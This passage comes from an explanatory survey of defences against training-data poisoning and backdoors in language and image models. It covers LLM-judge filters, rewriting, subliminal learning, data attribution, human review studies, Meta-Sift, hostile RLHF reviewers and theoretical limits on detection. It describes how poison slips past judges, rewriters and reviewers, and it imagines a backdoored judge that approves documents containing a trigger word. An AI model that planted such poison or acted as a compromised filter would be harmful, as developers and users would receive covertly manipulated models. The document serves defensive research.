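Without any treatment, the average was about 51%. Removing examples at random should not strengthen an attack, so a difference of five percentage points is probably due to chance. The informed judge's result is therefore hard to distinguish from no effect. Rewriting helped on average, but not every time. One model named the United Kingdom in 52% of its answers after rewriting, compared with 36% after random removal.

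The researchers also trained a classifier on the poison itself, using examples aimed at the same four targets. A real defender would almost never have these. The classifier had to sort examples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Its accuracy was about 30% according to the main text of the paper and 40% according to the appendix. On one of the four models, GPT-4.1 Mini, it had these effects:

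| Planted preference | Attack success after random removal | Attack success after the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 56% |
| Joseph Stalin | 59% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 36% |

The classifier stopped one of the four attacks, the one with Stalin as its target, and it also recognised the Stalin examples best. It left only 4,266 examples for the United Kingdom, but the attack worked as well with these as with the much larger dataset.

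### How much do these failures prove?

The main datasets in these tests were 100% poisoned, which makes the attack success rates a harsh measure of a filter. Draganov and colleagues had shown that the effect of this kind of poison depends on the percentage of the data that is poisoned, and a filter can't lower that percentage by removing examples when every example is poisoned.

The detection rates don't have this problem, and they suggest that the filters would do little better with a mixture. If a judge caught 5.8% of the poison, the best result in the table, and flagged no clean examples, a dataset that was 40% poisoned would still be 38.6% poisoned after filtering.

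The tests also assumed that the attacker could try out poisoned data beforehand on a judge much like the defender's, which makes the low detection rates less surprising. An attacker who skipped this step might be caught more often, but the judge was a commercial model that anyone could use, so a defender can't count on attackers skipping it.

The experiments were also limited in what they measured. The attack changed which person or country a model named as its favourite, which is very different from making an agent steal files. The answers were very short, and nobody has shown that the poison would work as well in long essays or computer code. Draganov and colleagues saw nothing suspicious in the examples, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers would.

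LLM judges have also missed less extreme poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used poison made of ordinary, relevant questions and answers to test an LLM judge and three models that learn what normal text looks like. The judge assessed each question-answer pair for relevance, safety, privacy and several other qualities. Most versions of the filters found no poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 and missed more than half of the poison.

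In both studies, the judges looked for bad content in examples that had none. Adding a quality filter does not solve this. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!* (2026) notes that many documented training pipelines select well-written examples and then remove harmful ones, and warns that poison can survive both steps. An example that is polite, well written and harmless on its own passes both filters, even if it teaches the model something harmful in combination with others.

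Examining the trained model may work better than examining its data. Draganov and colleagues asked the poisoned models direct questions and had another model judge the answers. The judging model found something odd in 100% of these tests, but also in 30% of the tests on a model trained on clean data. It did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Rewriting every example

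Rewriting is most promising against conventional backdoors, which need a fixed trigger. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested it on five backdoors that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Their own version gives the rewriter some help. For each training example, a search program finds similar examples in a collection known to be safe. The rewriter receives these along with the original and produces a new version. The average attack success rates were:

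| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting, three versions without safe examples | 40.2% to 42.9% |
| Rewriting with safe examples | 30.7% |
| CleanGen, which checks each word as the trained model writes | 49.0% |

Halloran and Bhatt also proved that safe examples make a safe rewrite more likely. The proof compares the method with and without those examples, so it doesn't guarantee that either version will work. A backdoor that succeeds 30.7% of the time is still dangerous, because an attacker who knows the trigger can try again.

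Rewriting added a modest amount of time. In a small test with an 8-billion-parameter model, rewriting, training and testing took 6.5 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes without rewriting. CleanGen took 34 minutes because it slows down every answer the model gives. Rewriting is done only once, before training, but using a large model to rewrite pretraining data would take an enormous amount of computation.

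Graf and colleagues found that rewriting works less well against false claims, because a faithful paraphrase keeps them. A developer could have the model correct false claims too, but the model would have to be able to identify them, and its own biases would enter the training data.

The poison used by Draganov and colleagues is harder to explain, because it often survived rewriting by a different model even though it had no visible message to preserve. They suggest that models learn to associate small habits of wording with particular people or places, and that some of these habits remain after rewriting, but nobody has yet identified which features matter.

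### Data with nothing to find

This behaviour is related to **subliminal learning**, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues described it in July 2025. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) summarise the original experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. A "teacher" model was told to love owls and then continued lists of numbers. A "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, trained on those lists. Afterwards, the student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

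Cloud and colleagues had filtered the lists so that only numbers and punctuation remained. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a format check alone removed between 23% and 38% of the lists. The researchers also used a teacher model that had learned to behave badly in many situations, and its student behaved worse too, even after they removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

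An AI filter that judges meaning can't catch this, because the data is only a list of numbers, with no claim, instruction or mention of owls. A larger model or a better prompt would not help, since even a correct reading of the list reveals nothing wrong.

The effect may be fragile, however. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) links it to LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a popular shortcut for fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers that the program adds to them. A higher setting, called the rank, means more numbers to train. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

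The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. A company that replaces the prompt might therefore remove the trait without knowing it was there.

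Researchers disagree about what this means. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites another group that also found the effect only with low-rank training (LoRA), but that group regards the limitation as part of how the effect works, not as an accident of the method. The distinction matters less to a defender than how common LoRA is. Many developers use it because it saves so much computing, and they would be exposed either way.

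The attack studied by Draganov and colleagues worked across models from different companies, whereas ordinary subliminal learning usually needs a teacher and student that began as the same model. But they trained their open models with LoRA, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Their results therefore don't show whether the poison would also work when all of a model's parameters are trained.

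### Patterns that no single example shows

A filter that checks one example at a time can miss a pattern that is obvious in the dataset as a whole. Suppose ordinary writers use "begin" half the time and "start" the other half, while the poisoned examples use "begin" 55% of the time. Seeing "begin" in a single example tells the filter almost nothing about whether that example is poisoned. If it flagged every example containing "begin", it would catch 55% of the poisoned examples but also wrongly flag 50% of the ordinary ones.

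In 10,000 clean examples, "begin" would appear about 5,000 times, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 100. A poisoned dataset of the same size would contain it about 5,500 times. A developer who saw this difference would know that something was wrong with the dataset, but still could not tell which examples to delete, since half of them would contain "begin" anyway. To notice the difference at all, the developer would have to think of counting this word, out of many thousands, and know how often it normally appears.

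*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that filters which examine examples one at a time have a basic weakness, because an attack can consist entirely of examples that are harmless individually. Detection depends heavily on what the defender knows. When Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of these attacks with harmless content and gave a judge a detailed description of the attacks, the judge caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones.

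Instead of judging what an example means, a developer can try to calculate what it does to the model. This is called **data attribution**. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested it on lists of numbers that carried a preference for an animal. The standard formula estimates the influence of a training example *z* on a behaviour *q* as

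*influence(z, q) = g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(q)*

Here *g(z)* is the gradient for the example and *g(q)* is the gradient for the behaviour, such as answering "dog" to a question about favourite animals. The matrix *H* gives the curvature of the loss in each direction, and its inverse corrects for that curvature. The influence is positive if learning the example would also make the answer "dog" more likely. The developer removes the examples, or the individual tokens, with the highest influence.

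This worked very well for one model with 3 billion parameters and a preference for dogs. Training on only the top-scoring 10% of tokens produced as strong a preference as training on all of them, so the method had found the tokens responsible for it. The method worked much less well when the same model's preference was for elephants. On a model with 7 billion parameters, scores for whole examples were almost useless, except when the preference was for dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

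Removing tokens generally worked better than removing whole examples. Weckbecker and colleagues think this is because the signal lies in a few tokens scattered over many examples. If so, averaging over a whole list of numbers dilutes the signal, and deleting the list discards mostly harmless numbers.

The bigger obstacle is that the developer has to choose the behaviour *q*. Someone who already suspects a preference for dogs can calculate which tokens cause it, but the formula doesn't identify which behaviours to test for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing methods of preventing subliminal learning also require the defender to know the trait in advance. Some newer methods compare whole datasets instead, which may reveal that a dataset is unusual before anyone knows what a model would learn from it.

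### When the filter model is the problem

A filter model can make mistakes, be biased, or be poisoned itself. Simple mistakes are the easiest of these problems to find, because a developer can plant known poison, compare the filter's decisions with people's, and count the errors. Zhang and colleagues compared language models' decisions with people's before their study of faulty technical text, and decided not to rely on the models at all.

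Biases are harder to see if the same model does several jobs. In the pipeline built by O'Brien and colleagues, one language model wrote the list of forbidden terms, labelled tens of thousands of documents for training the classifier, and labelled some of the documents used to test it. If that model had missed some part of the subject, the classifier would probably have learned to miss it too, and the test documents labelled by the model would not have revealed the gap. The researchers also had experts label papers, which provided an independent check, but only on scientific writing. The researchers mention cultural bias as a known problem in content moderation, where a filter can discard harmless writing by some groups more often than by others.

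Rewriting carries a further risk, because the filter model's text becomes the training data. Gisler and colleagues demonstrated this risk with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They instructed it to love a certain animal and then had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, such as software updates and microscopes. An LLM judge discarded every paraphrase that was not almost perfectly faithful, and the researchers removed any that contained words linked to the animal.

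They fine-tuned another copy of the model on 10,000 of these paraphrases. This copy named the dolphin as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral model. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and under 3 points for wolves and elephants. For owls, the researchers could not rule out chance.

In a second test, the dolphin-loving model paraphrased insults about dolphins. The paraphrases remained insulting, and a second judge found softened insults in fewer than 0.5% of them. Yet the model trained on them still preferred dolphins by 18.1 points more than the neutral copy did. A developer who used the dolphin-loving model to rewrite and clean a dataset would have added a preference that could not be detected by checking the wording.

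The rewriter and the trained model in this experiment were copies of the same model, which is the case where subliminal learning works best. Using a rewriter from another company would probably reduce the risk but may not remove it, since Draganov and colleagues' poison passed between model families. Gisler and colleagues recommend recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model for unwanted traits, which is easier than searching its output for traces of them.

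A deliberately poisoned filter would be worse than a biased one. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Draganov and colleagues tested this case, but the danger follows from how backdoors work. Suppose an attacker had planted a backdoor in a popular judge, so that it approved any document containing "plimberwick". The judge would do well in ordinary tests but let through the documents that the attacker had marked. A developer can partly guard against this by running two judges from unrelated suppliers on the same data and removing whatever either one flags. That roughly doubles the cost and adds false positives, and it fails if both suppliers trained on the same poisoned web pages.

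Outsiders can rarely check how much filtering affects the best-known models. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they tested the result.

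## Can people find poisoned examples, and do tools help them?

Developers often judge an AI filter by comparing its decisions with people's, which makes sense only if people can recognise poison. In tests, reviewers found nearly all of some kinds of poison and almost none of others, depending mostly on whether the poison left a visible mistake, such as a picture with the wrong label.

### What human cleaning involves

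The simplest method is to inspect a sample. Suppose a company has 50,000 reported messages for its spam filter, 100 of them poisoned, and its staff read 1,500. If they recognise every poisoned message they see, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance that they find none is

*(1 − εd)ⁿ*

where *ε* is the poisoned share, *d* the staff's detection rate and *n* the number of messages they read. If they recognise only 5% of the poison, they have to read about 30,000 messages for the same chance. A sample can reveal an attack, but it leaves most of the poison in the data, so the staff then have to search for the rest.

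In relabelling, people label the examples again and the developer checks any whose label changes. This should expose false labels, but not clean-label poisoning. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists relabelling with updated guidelines or retrained staff among the standard remedies for poor data. A developer can also show each example to several reviewers and keep the majority's answer.

People can check a few hundred or a few thousand examples one by one to build the small trusted set that many automatic defences need. Reject On Negative Impact, for instance, can't measure the harm an example does without clean data to compare it with.

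### How long it takes

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, timed software engineers as they searched sets of 375 short pieces of Python code for poison. The engineers took an average of 44 to 126 minutes per set, depending on the attack, or 7 to 20 seconds per example. At that pace, one person would need about 100 to 280 hours to read a fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples, which is two and a half to seven weeks of full-time work. Three reviewers per example would bring the total to 300 to 840 hours, which many companies could afford.

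Pretraining corpora are too large for people to review in full. At 30 seconds per document, which is only enough to skim a web page, a billion documents would take 8.3 million hours, or more than 4,000 people working for a year. Even sampling is slow when poison is rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned documents among a billion, reviewers would have to skim about 12 million documents, which would take 100,000 hours. Software therefore has to choose the small part of the corpus that people check.

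### The test with 48 experts

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how well professionals find poisoned pictures. An influential survey had blamed poisoning on a lack of human supervision, which implied that inspection would prevent it.

The researchers prepared 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and poisoned 10% of the pictures in each, using a different attack for each dataset. They recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and assigned three experts to each dataset. Each expert inspected only one dataset, so none could learn from an earlier round. The experts saw each picture with its label and decided whether the picture was clean and matched the label.

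| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned pictures found | Poisoned share after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 91.67% | 1.0% |
| Label and picture | 10 | 89.2% | 1.3% |
| Picture only | 5 | Under 14% | About 9.5% |

The experts also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. The last column applies that rate to all three kinds of attack and shows how much of the remaining data would be poisoned if a developer deleted everything the experts flagged.

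Many of the ten attacks that changed both label and picture used triggers that are hard to see. This made little difference, because an expert can spot a truck labelled "deer" without noticing the trigger. When the label was correct, the only clue was a slight alteration to a picture 32 pixels wide. Experts missed more than 86% of these poisoned pictures on average, compared with 90% for someone who flagged a tenth of all pictures at random.

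A detection rate of 89.2% may not be enough to stop a backdoor. If an attacker poisoned 2,500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, experts detecting them at that rate would miss 270. In experiments by Tran and colleagues, 250 pictures with a small mark and a false label were enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on the same dataset.

### Sharper pictures, code and prompts

Zeng and colleagues used only one dataset of tiny pictures and proposed that others study whether higher resolution helps. A more recent test suggests it may not. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied training pictures made by an image generator, with a trigger added during generation. They told 20 people what triggers typically look like, then showed them groups of five pictures and asked which one was poisoned.

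The participants chose the wrong picture 80.22% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing. They did no better on detailed photographs of cars (79.45% wrong) than on small CIFAR-10 pictures (80.78%). Models could still learn the trigger, and the attack succeeded between 40% and 98% of the time across six datasets. The task was easier than real cleaning because the participants knew that every group contained exactly one poisoned picture. However, Xiang and colleagues point out that generated pictures already contain small flaws, which makes a trigger harder to notice than it would be in a real photograph.

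The engineers in the study by Yang and colleagues each had at least four years' experience with Python. There were only three of them, and they searched for three kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Poisoned examples found | Flags that were wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same useless code in every poisoned example | 100% | 2% | 44 minutes |
| Useless code that varies between examples | 89% | 16% | 67 minutes |
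| Changed variable names | 4% | 97% | 126 minutes |

One engineer said he noticed a familiar error-handling statement while skimming, then used his editor's search function to find the other copies. This is probably the simplest way to combine a person with a tool, and it worked perfectly for the repeated code. It failed when the useless code varied, because there was no fixed text to search for, so the engineers had to read the code again.

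The three engineers could not reliably spot examples poisoned by changing variable names. One found none, and said he had eventually started flagging messy code. The other two flagged 20 and 23 examples and found one poisoned example each, about as many as they would have found by guessing. Without a defence, this attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on every model the researchers tried.

*SABER* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in written programming tasks. The attack put a pair of asterisks around an important word, as many people do for emphasis, and this trigger made a model reverse a comparison in its plan for the program. Three graduate students found 3.17% of these poisoned examples, compared with 85.71% and 100% for two older attacks. The study doesn't report how often the students flagged clean examples.

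Both small studies have an obvious weakness because the researchers designed the attack that turned out hardest to find and had an interest in that result. But the same reviewers found most or all of the older poison, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the result. They also knew to look for poison, whereas ordinary labelling staff usually have no reason to suspect any.

### Do people and language models agree about errors?

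People do much better when they look for factual and logical errors instead of hidden signals. Zhang and colleagues had three researchers check their 322 samples from Poison Fountain for functions that don't exist, real functions used wrongly, false facts and broken logic. The researchers worked separately, using the same written definitions of these defects, and agreed almost perfectly on which documents were defective.

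The usual measure of agreement is **kappa**, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the share of documents on which two judges agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree if each flagged as many documents as they actually did, but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three researchers scored 0.92 on a version of kappa for more than two judges.

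Zhang and colleagues then gave six language models the same definitions. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the human verdict on 77% of the documents, which sounds respectable. But the researchers had found defects in 68.0% of the documents and the model in 64.6%, so the two would have agreed on about 55% by chance:

*pₑ = 0.680 × 0.646 + 0.320 × 0.354 ≈ 0.55*

That makes kappa about 0.48. The six models ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

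Three models estimated the share of defective documents quite accurately, but they flagged different documents than the researchers did. A developer could use such a model to estimate how bad a dataset is, but not to decide what to delete. The models came closest to the researchers on false facts and functions that don't exist, which a reader can often check from a single line. They did worst on broken logic and misused functions, which require reading the whole document. The researchers found misused functions in 40.4% of the documents, while no model found them in more than 28.6%.

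None of the six was a leading model at the end of 2026, and a stronger one might match people better. The human result is also limited, because the researchers could have agreed on the same mistakes and all 322 documents came from a service that inserts errors on purpose. Ordinary code also contains accidental bugs, so the test doesn't show that people could tell sabotage from carelessness.

### Letting software choose what people read

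In **ranked review**, software sorts the examples by how suspicious they look, and people check only the top of the list. In Dey and Islam's harder test, on dogs and cats, a reviewer would have to check the top 3,432 of 50,000 pictures to find 90% of the 1,500 false labels. At 7 seconds per picture, this would take less than 7 hours, compared with almost 100 for the whole dataset.

But the reviewer would also mistake some of the poison for clean data. If the reviewer recognised 91.67% of the false labels, as people did in the test by Zeng and colleagues, about 260 would remain in the data. The number could be higher, because cats and dogs are hard to tell apart at 32 pixels. Automatically deleting everything at the top of the list would leave only 150, but it would also remove 2,082 clean pictures. Human review makes sense here if those pictures are hard to replace. Otherwise, automatic deletion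 is cheaper and safer.

*SAFER* (2025) describes a tool that could support this kind of review for preference data, which people create by choosing the better of two chatbot answers. A reward model learns from these choices to score new answers. The tool breaks the reward model's internal numbers into features a person can interpret, then uses them to find the choices that affect safety most. The researchers use it to clean data directly, but a developer could have people review the selected choices first.

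A bad ranking is worse than none because it directs people away from the poison. Zeng and colleagues tested five scoring methods by selecting the pictures that each rated least suspicious. In one test, the attacker had labelled 1,000 cats as dogs, so 16.7% of the pictures labelled "dog" were mislabelled. Among the 100 "dogs" that a loss-based method rated least suspicious, 31% were mislabelled. In a test with a clean-label backdoor, all 100 pictures that another method selected were poisoned.

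### How little poison spoils a trusted set

A trusted set has to be very clean. Zeng and colleagues gave several defences a trusted set, then replaced a few of its pictures with poisoned ones:

| Defence | Size of trusted set | Result with a clean set | Poisoned pictures added | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, which finds poisoned pictures | 100 | 99.95% of poison found | 1 | 3.11% of poison found |
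| I-BAU, which removes a backdoor from a model | 1,000 | 12.58% attack success | 8 | 81.82% attack success |
| Neural Cleanse, which also removes a backdoor | 1,000 | 18.83% attack success | 30 | 62.67% attack success |
| MW-Net, which trains a model despite false labels | 100 | 91.18% accuracy | 20 | 81.84% accuracy |

People who check pictures once are unlikely to produce a set this clean. With attacks that change both the label and the picture, 1.3% of the pictures the experts approved would still be poisoned. A trusted set of 1,000 approved pictures would contain about 13 poisoned ones, more than the 8 that ruined I-BAU. A set of 100 would have a 73% chance of containing at least one, and one is enough to ruin the frequency detector.

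The developer could accept only pictures that three experts have all approved. If the experts' mistakes were independent, a set of 1,000 would probably contain no poison with a false label. The experts would reject about a quarter of the clean pictures, but this matters little when the developer needs only 1,000. But if an attack changes only the picture, 8.6% of the approved pictures would still be poisoned, and adding reviewers doesn't help much when none of them can see the alteration. Even for false labels, the calculation may be too optimistic, because Zeng and colleagues report only the experts' average results, not how often they missed the same pictures.

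### Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues therefore built a program, Meta-Sift, to select a trusted set from poisoned data without human help. It relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean examples makes large errors on poisoned ones.

Suppose six messages are labeled "wanted", but two of them are junk containing the word "plimberwick", planted by an attacker. The developer sets two messages aside, trains a filter on the other four and a collection of spam, and measures the total loss on the two set aside. If those are the planted messages, the filter classifies them as spam and the loss might be 7.8. If they are genuine, the filter was trained on similar ones and the loss might be 0.2. The split with the highest loss separates the poison from the rest.

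With thousands of examples, there are far too many possible splits to try. Meta-Sift instead gives each example *zᵢ* a weight *vᵢ* between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the example belongs entirely to the training part. It then tries to solve two problems at once:

- Choose the model's parameters *θ* to minimise *Σ vᵢ L(θ, zᵢ)*, the loss on the training part.
- Choose the weights to maximise *Σ (1 − vᵢ) L(θ, zᵢ)*, the loss on the part set aside.

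The program works as follows:

1. It trains a model on the whole dataset once, with every weight set to 1.
2. It goes through the data a second time in small batches. For each batch, it makes a trial update to the model and measures the loss on the examples with low weights. It then adjusts a small network that turns an example's loss into a weight, and updates the model for real with the new weights.
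3. It repeats the first two steps from different random starting points, usually five times. Each run produces a "Sifter", which consists of a model and a weight network.
4. It gives each Sifter randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the pictures. A clean picture should keep a high weight despite these changes.
5. It averages the weights from all the Sifters and selects the pictures with the highest average in each class.

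The researchers tested Meta-Sift on small photographs, traffic signs, faces and larger photographs, with up to twelve attacks on each. It selected 1,000 pictures from each of the first three datasets, and none of them were poisoned in any test. On CIFAR-10 this took about 500 seconds, while three of the five older methods needed more than 5,400 seconds. The results held when the poisoned share of the attacked class was as low as 1% or as high as 40%.

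The pictures Meta-Sift selected also worked well as a trusted set. In a test with traffic signs, I-BAU reduced a backdoor's success rate from 97.43% to 10.65% using Meta-Sift's selection and to 12.58% using pictures known to be clean. When I-BAU used pictures chosen at random from the poisoned dataset, the backdoor still succeeded 96.55% of the time.

Meta-Sift has two limits. It assumes that most examples in each class are clean. When half were poisoned, the sets it selected contained between a quarter and two thirds as much poison as a random selection. It can also reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for other defences to use but too little to train a good model.

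The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the method and had all the data. This attacker altered the poisoned pictures so that a clean model, or a previous set of Sifters, would accept them. The new selections still contained no poison. This proves little for one clean-label backdoor, because the disguise reduced the attack success rate from 100% to less than 10%. The result for a backdoor with false labels is stronger evidence, because the disguised attack still worked about 90% of the time. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a better attack could evade the method.

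A person could check the 1,000 selected pictures in about two hours, at 7 seconds each. This would add some protection against false labels but very little against invisible triggers. Zeng and colleagues did not test Meta-Sift with a human check, and they used it only on image classification. The method might not work for language models, because their training text has no classes to balance and poisoned text may be easier to learn than clean text.

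### Auditors who can see the training data

Reviewers can also use the data to decide how to test the finished model. Someone who notices "plimberwick" in 300 of the spam filter's training messages can add the word to some spam messages and see whether the filter lets them through.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested this approach with AI agents in place of people. When a company lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data, a customer can misuse that access to remove the model's safeguards. An agent examined the customer's dataset, questioned the model before and after fine-tuning, and judged whether the fine-tuning was harmful. It detected several types of attack, including some that hid harmful content in a cipher. An auditor who suspects a cipher can send the model a coded request and read the reply.

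The agents needed only ordinary access to the model, not its parameters, and a typical audit lasted about 20 turns. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still adapt to the auditor. The method also depends on the data containing some clue to the hidden behaviour, and the ordinary-looking answers in which Draganov and colleagues planted preferences might not contain one.

### When the reviewers are the source of the poison

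Chatbots learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between answers. Those choices become training data, so a reviewer can do the same damage as an outside attacker.

Most bad labels are not deliberate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people's judgments vary with their instructions, culture, expertise and tiredness, and even with the layout of the screen. Reviewers tend to prefer longer answers, and a fluent wrong answer can beat a correct one. The book suggests remedies including fact-checking and expert reviewers. These biases also help an attacker whose false claims are well written.

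Showing each example to several people works well against random mistakes. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. It doesn't help when reviewers tend to err in the same direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found this pattern in two datasets of human judgments. Removing the reviewers who answered inconsistently changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would have made the original verdicts look more certain without making them more accurate.

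A hostile reviewer may need to change very few labels. *SAFER* cites a backdoor that required poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, and attacks that manipulated a model by reversing 0.3% of the choices. Both figures are far below the 5% that an earlier backdoor needed. In a dataset of 50,000 comparisons, 0.3% is 150. If 300 reviewers divided that dataset equally, each would label about 167 comparisons, so one reviewer could reverse 150 alone.

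Other results are more reassuring. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add new comparisons may need a large number of them. It also cites an attack that reverses a small number of existing choices, but the attacker picks the most useful ones. A reviewer who sees only their assigned comparisons has fewer to choose from.

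Majority voting makes the attack harder still. Suppose a share *h* of the reviewers are hostile and work together, everyone else answers correctly, and the developer assigns three reviewers to each comparison at random. The attackers control the result when they hold at least two of the three votes, which happens with a probability of

*3h² − 2h³*

If 1% of reviewers are hostile, they would control 500 of 50,000 comparisons without voting but only about 15 with it. If 5% are hostile, they would still control about 360 with voting, which is more than the 150 in the example above. There seems to be no published test of how well voting works against reviewers who really are hostile. The calculation overstates the protection from voting when the two answers are nearly equal in quality, because honest reviewers will then often side with the hostile ones by chance.

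Companies often catch bad reviewers by mixing in questions with known answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* explains that this is difficult with preferences, because reasonable people disagree and no answer is certainly correct. A hostile reviewer could also answer every ordinary question honestly and cheat only when the trigger appears. Voting protects the data only if the three votes come from three different people, so a developer who hires reviewers online has to stop one person from opening several accounts.

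## Can any method guarantee protection against poisoning?

Every defence described so far failed against some kind of poison, often because the attacker knew how it worked. A guarantee would have to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A filter could provide one by finding every poisoned example, but there are strong arguments that such a filter is impossible. The alternative is a training method that produces a safe model even with the poison still in the data. Researchers have proved guarantees for some training methods, but these cover only small amounts of poison and are not practical for pretraining.

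### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack or the clean data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models trained on these pictures leaned towards "cat" whenever a picture of something else contained a hat. The labels were still correct, and cats sometimes wear hats in real photographs. To remove the altered pictures, a filter would have to treat hats as suspicious and collars as normal, and nothing in the data justifies that.

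Some triggers exist without any attack. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the original ImageNet classify the picture as "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar triggers in published models trained on clean data. A detector that flagged every possible trigger would therefore also flag clean data.

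These examples make the claim plausible but don't prove it. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a statistical test and proves that no detector can work against every attacker unless the data can take only a very small number of values. A detector therefore has to use some knowledge of the attacker, although it can still work well in particular situations.

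Developers do know things that are not in the data. They know that "plimberwick" is not a word, that a truck is not a deer, and perhaps which account sent a message. The theory rules out a filter that works against everything, not one that makes good use of such knowledge. But each defence then depends on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues show how each kind can fail:

| Assumption | Example of a defence | When it fails |
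|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples have distinctive features | Spectral signatures | The attacker makes their features resemble those of clean examples |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | Searching for a small change that flips the model's answers | The trigger is large but natural, such as a hat |
| Learning the poison does not help with clean examples | Removing examples that do not help the model with the rest | The poison has correct labels |
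| Common features are enough to learn the task | Splitting the data and taking a vote | The task depends on rare examples |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose another assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

*s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)*

where *g(k)* is how strongly the model favours the given label, on average, for examples with the feature when *k* other such examples are in the training data. A working backdoor must be strong for some value of *k*, because the model ignores the trigger when there is no poison and responds to it when all the poison is present.

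Khaddaj and colleagues say that if a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, so there is no reason to prefer removing the planted one. That is reasonable if the aim is to remove the easiest way of manipulating the model. But a developer who removed the natural feature instead would delete useful clean examples and leave the poison in place.

To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small models for each of eight attacks, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. Without a defence, models correctly classified 11% to 76% of pictures with the trigger. After the filter removed the most suspicious 10% of the data (20% in one test), they correctly classified 83% to 85%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

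The assumption failed at first in a test where 5% of the data was poisoned. Half the dataset still contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was almost zero. Using a random 30% of the data solved the problem, but the researchers could see the failure only because they knew which pictures were poisoned. Nobody can afford to use this method on large language models either, because it would require training them 100,000 times.

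### Spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) investigated when a backdoor is possible. Suppose a spam filter adds up a weight for each word in a message, and no clean message contains "plimberwick". The weight for that word can then take any value without changing the score of any clean message. An attacker can use this freedom to plant a backdoor.

Manoj and Blum call the amount of such freedom **memorisation capacity**. It is the largest number of separate groups of unusual inputs that a type of model can label in any combination while still labelling clean data correctly. For a filter with weights for 50,000 words, of which clean messages use only 30,000, the capacity is at least 20,000. Their theorems assume that:

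- the model sorts examples into two classes, each with at least 2% of the clean data
- some model of the chosen type labels all clean data correctly
- the trigger does not change an example's correct label, and the poisoned examples carry the wrong label
- training finds the model with the fewest errors on the training data.

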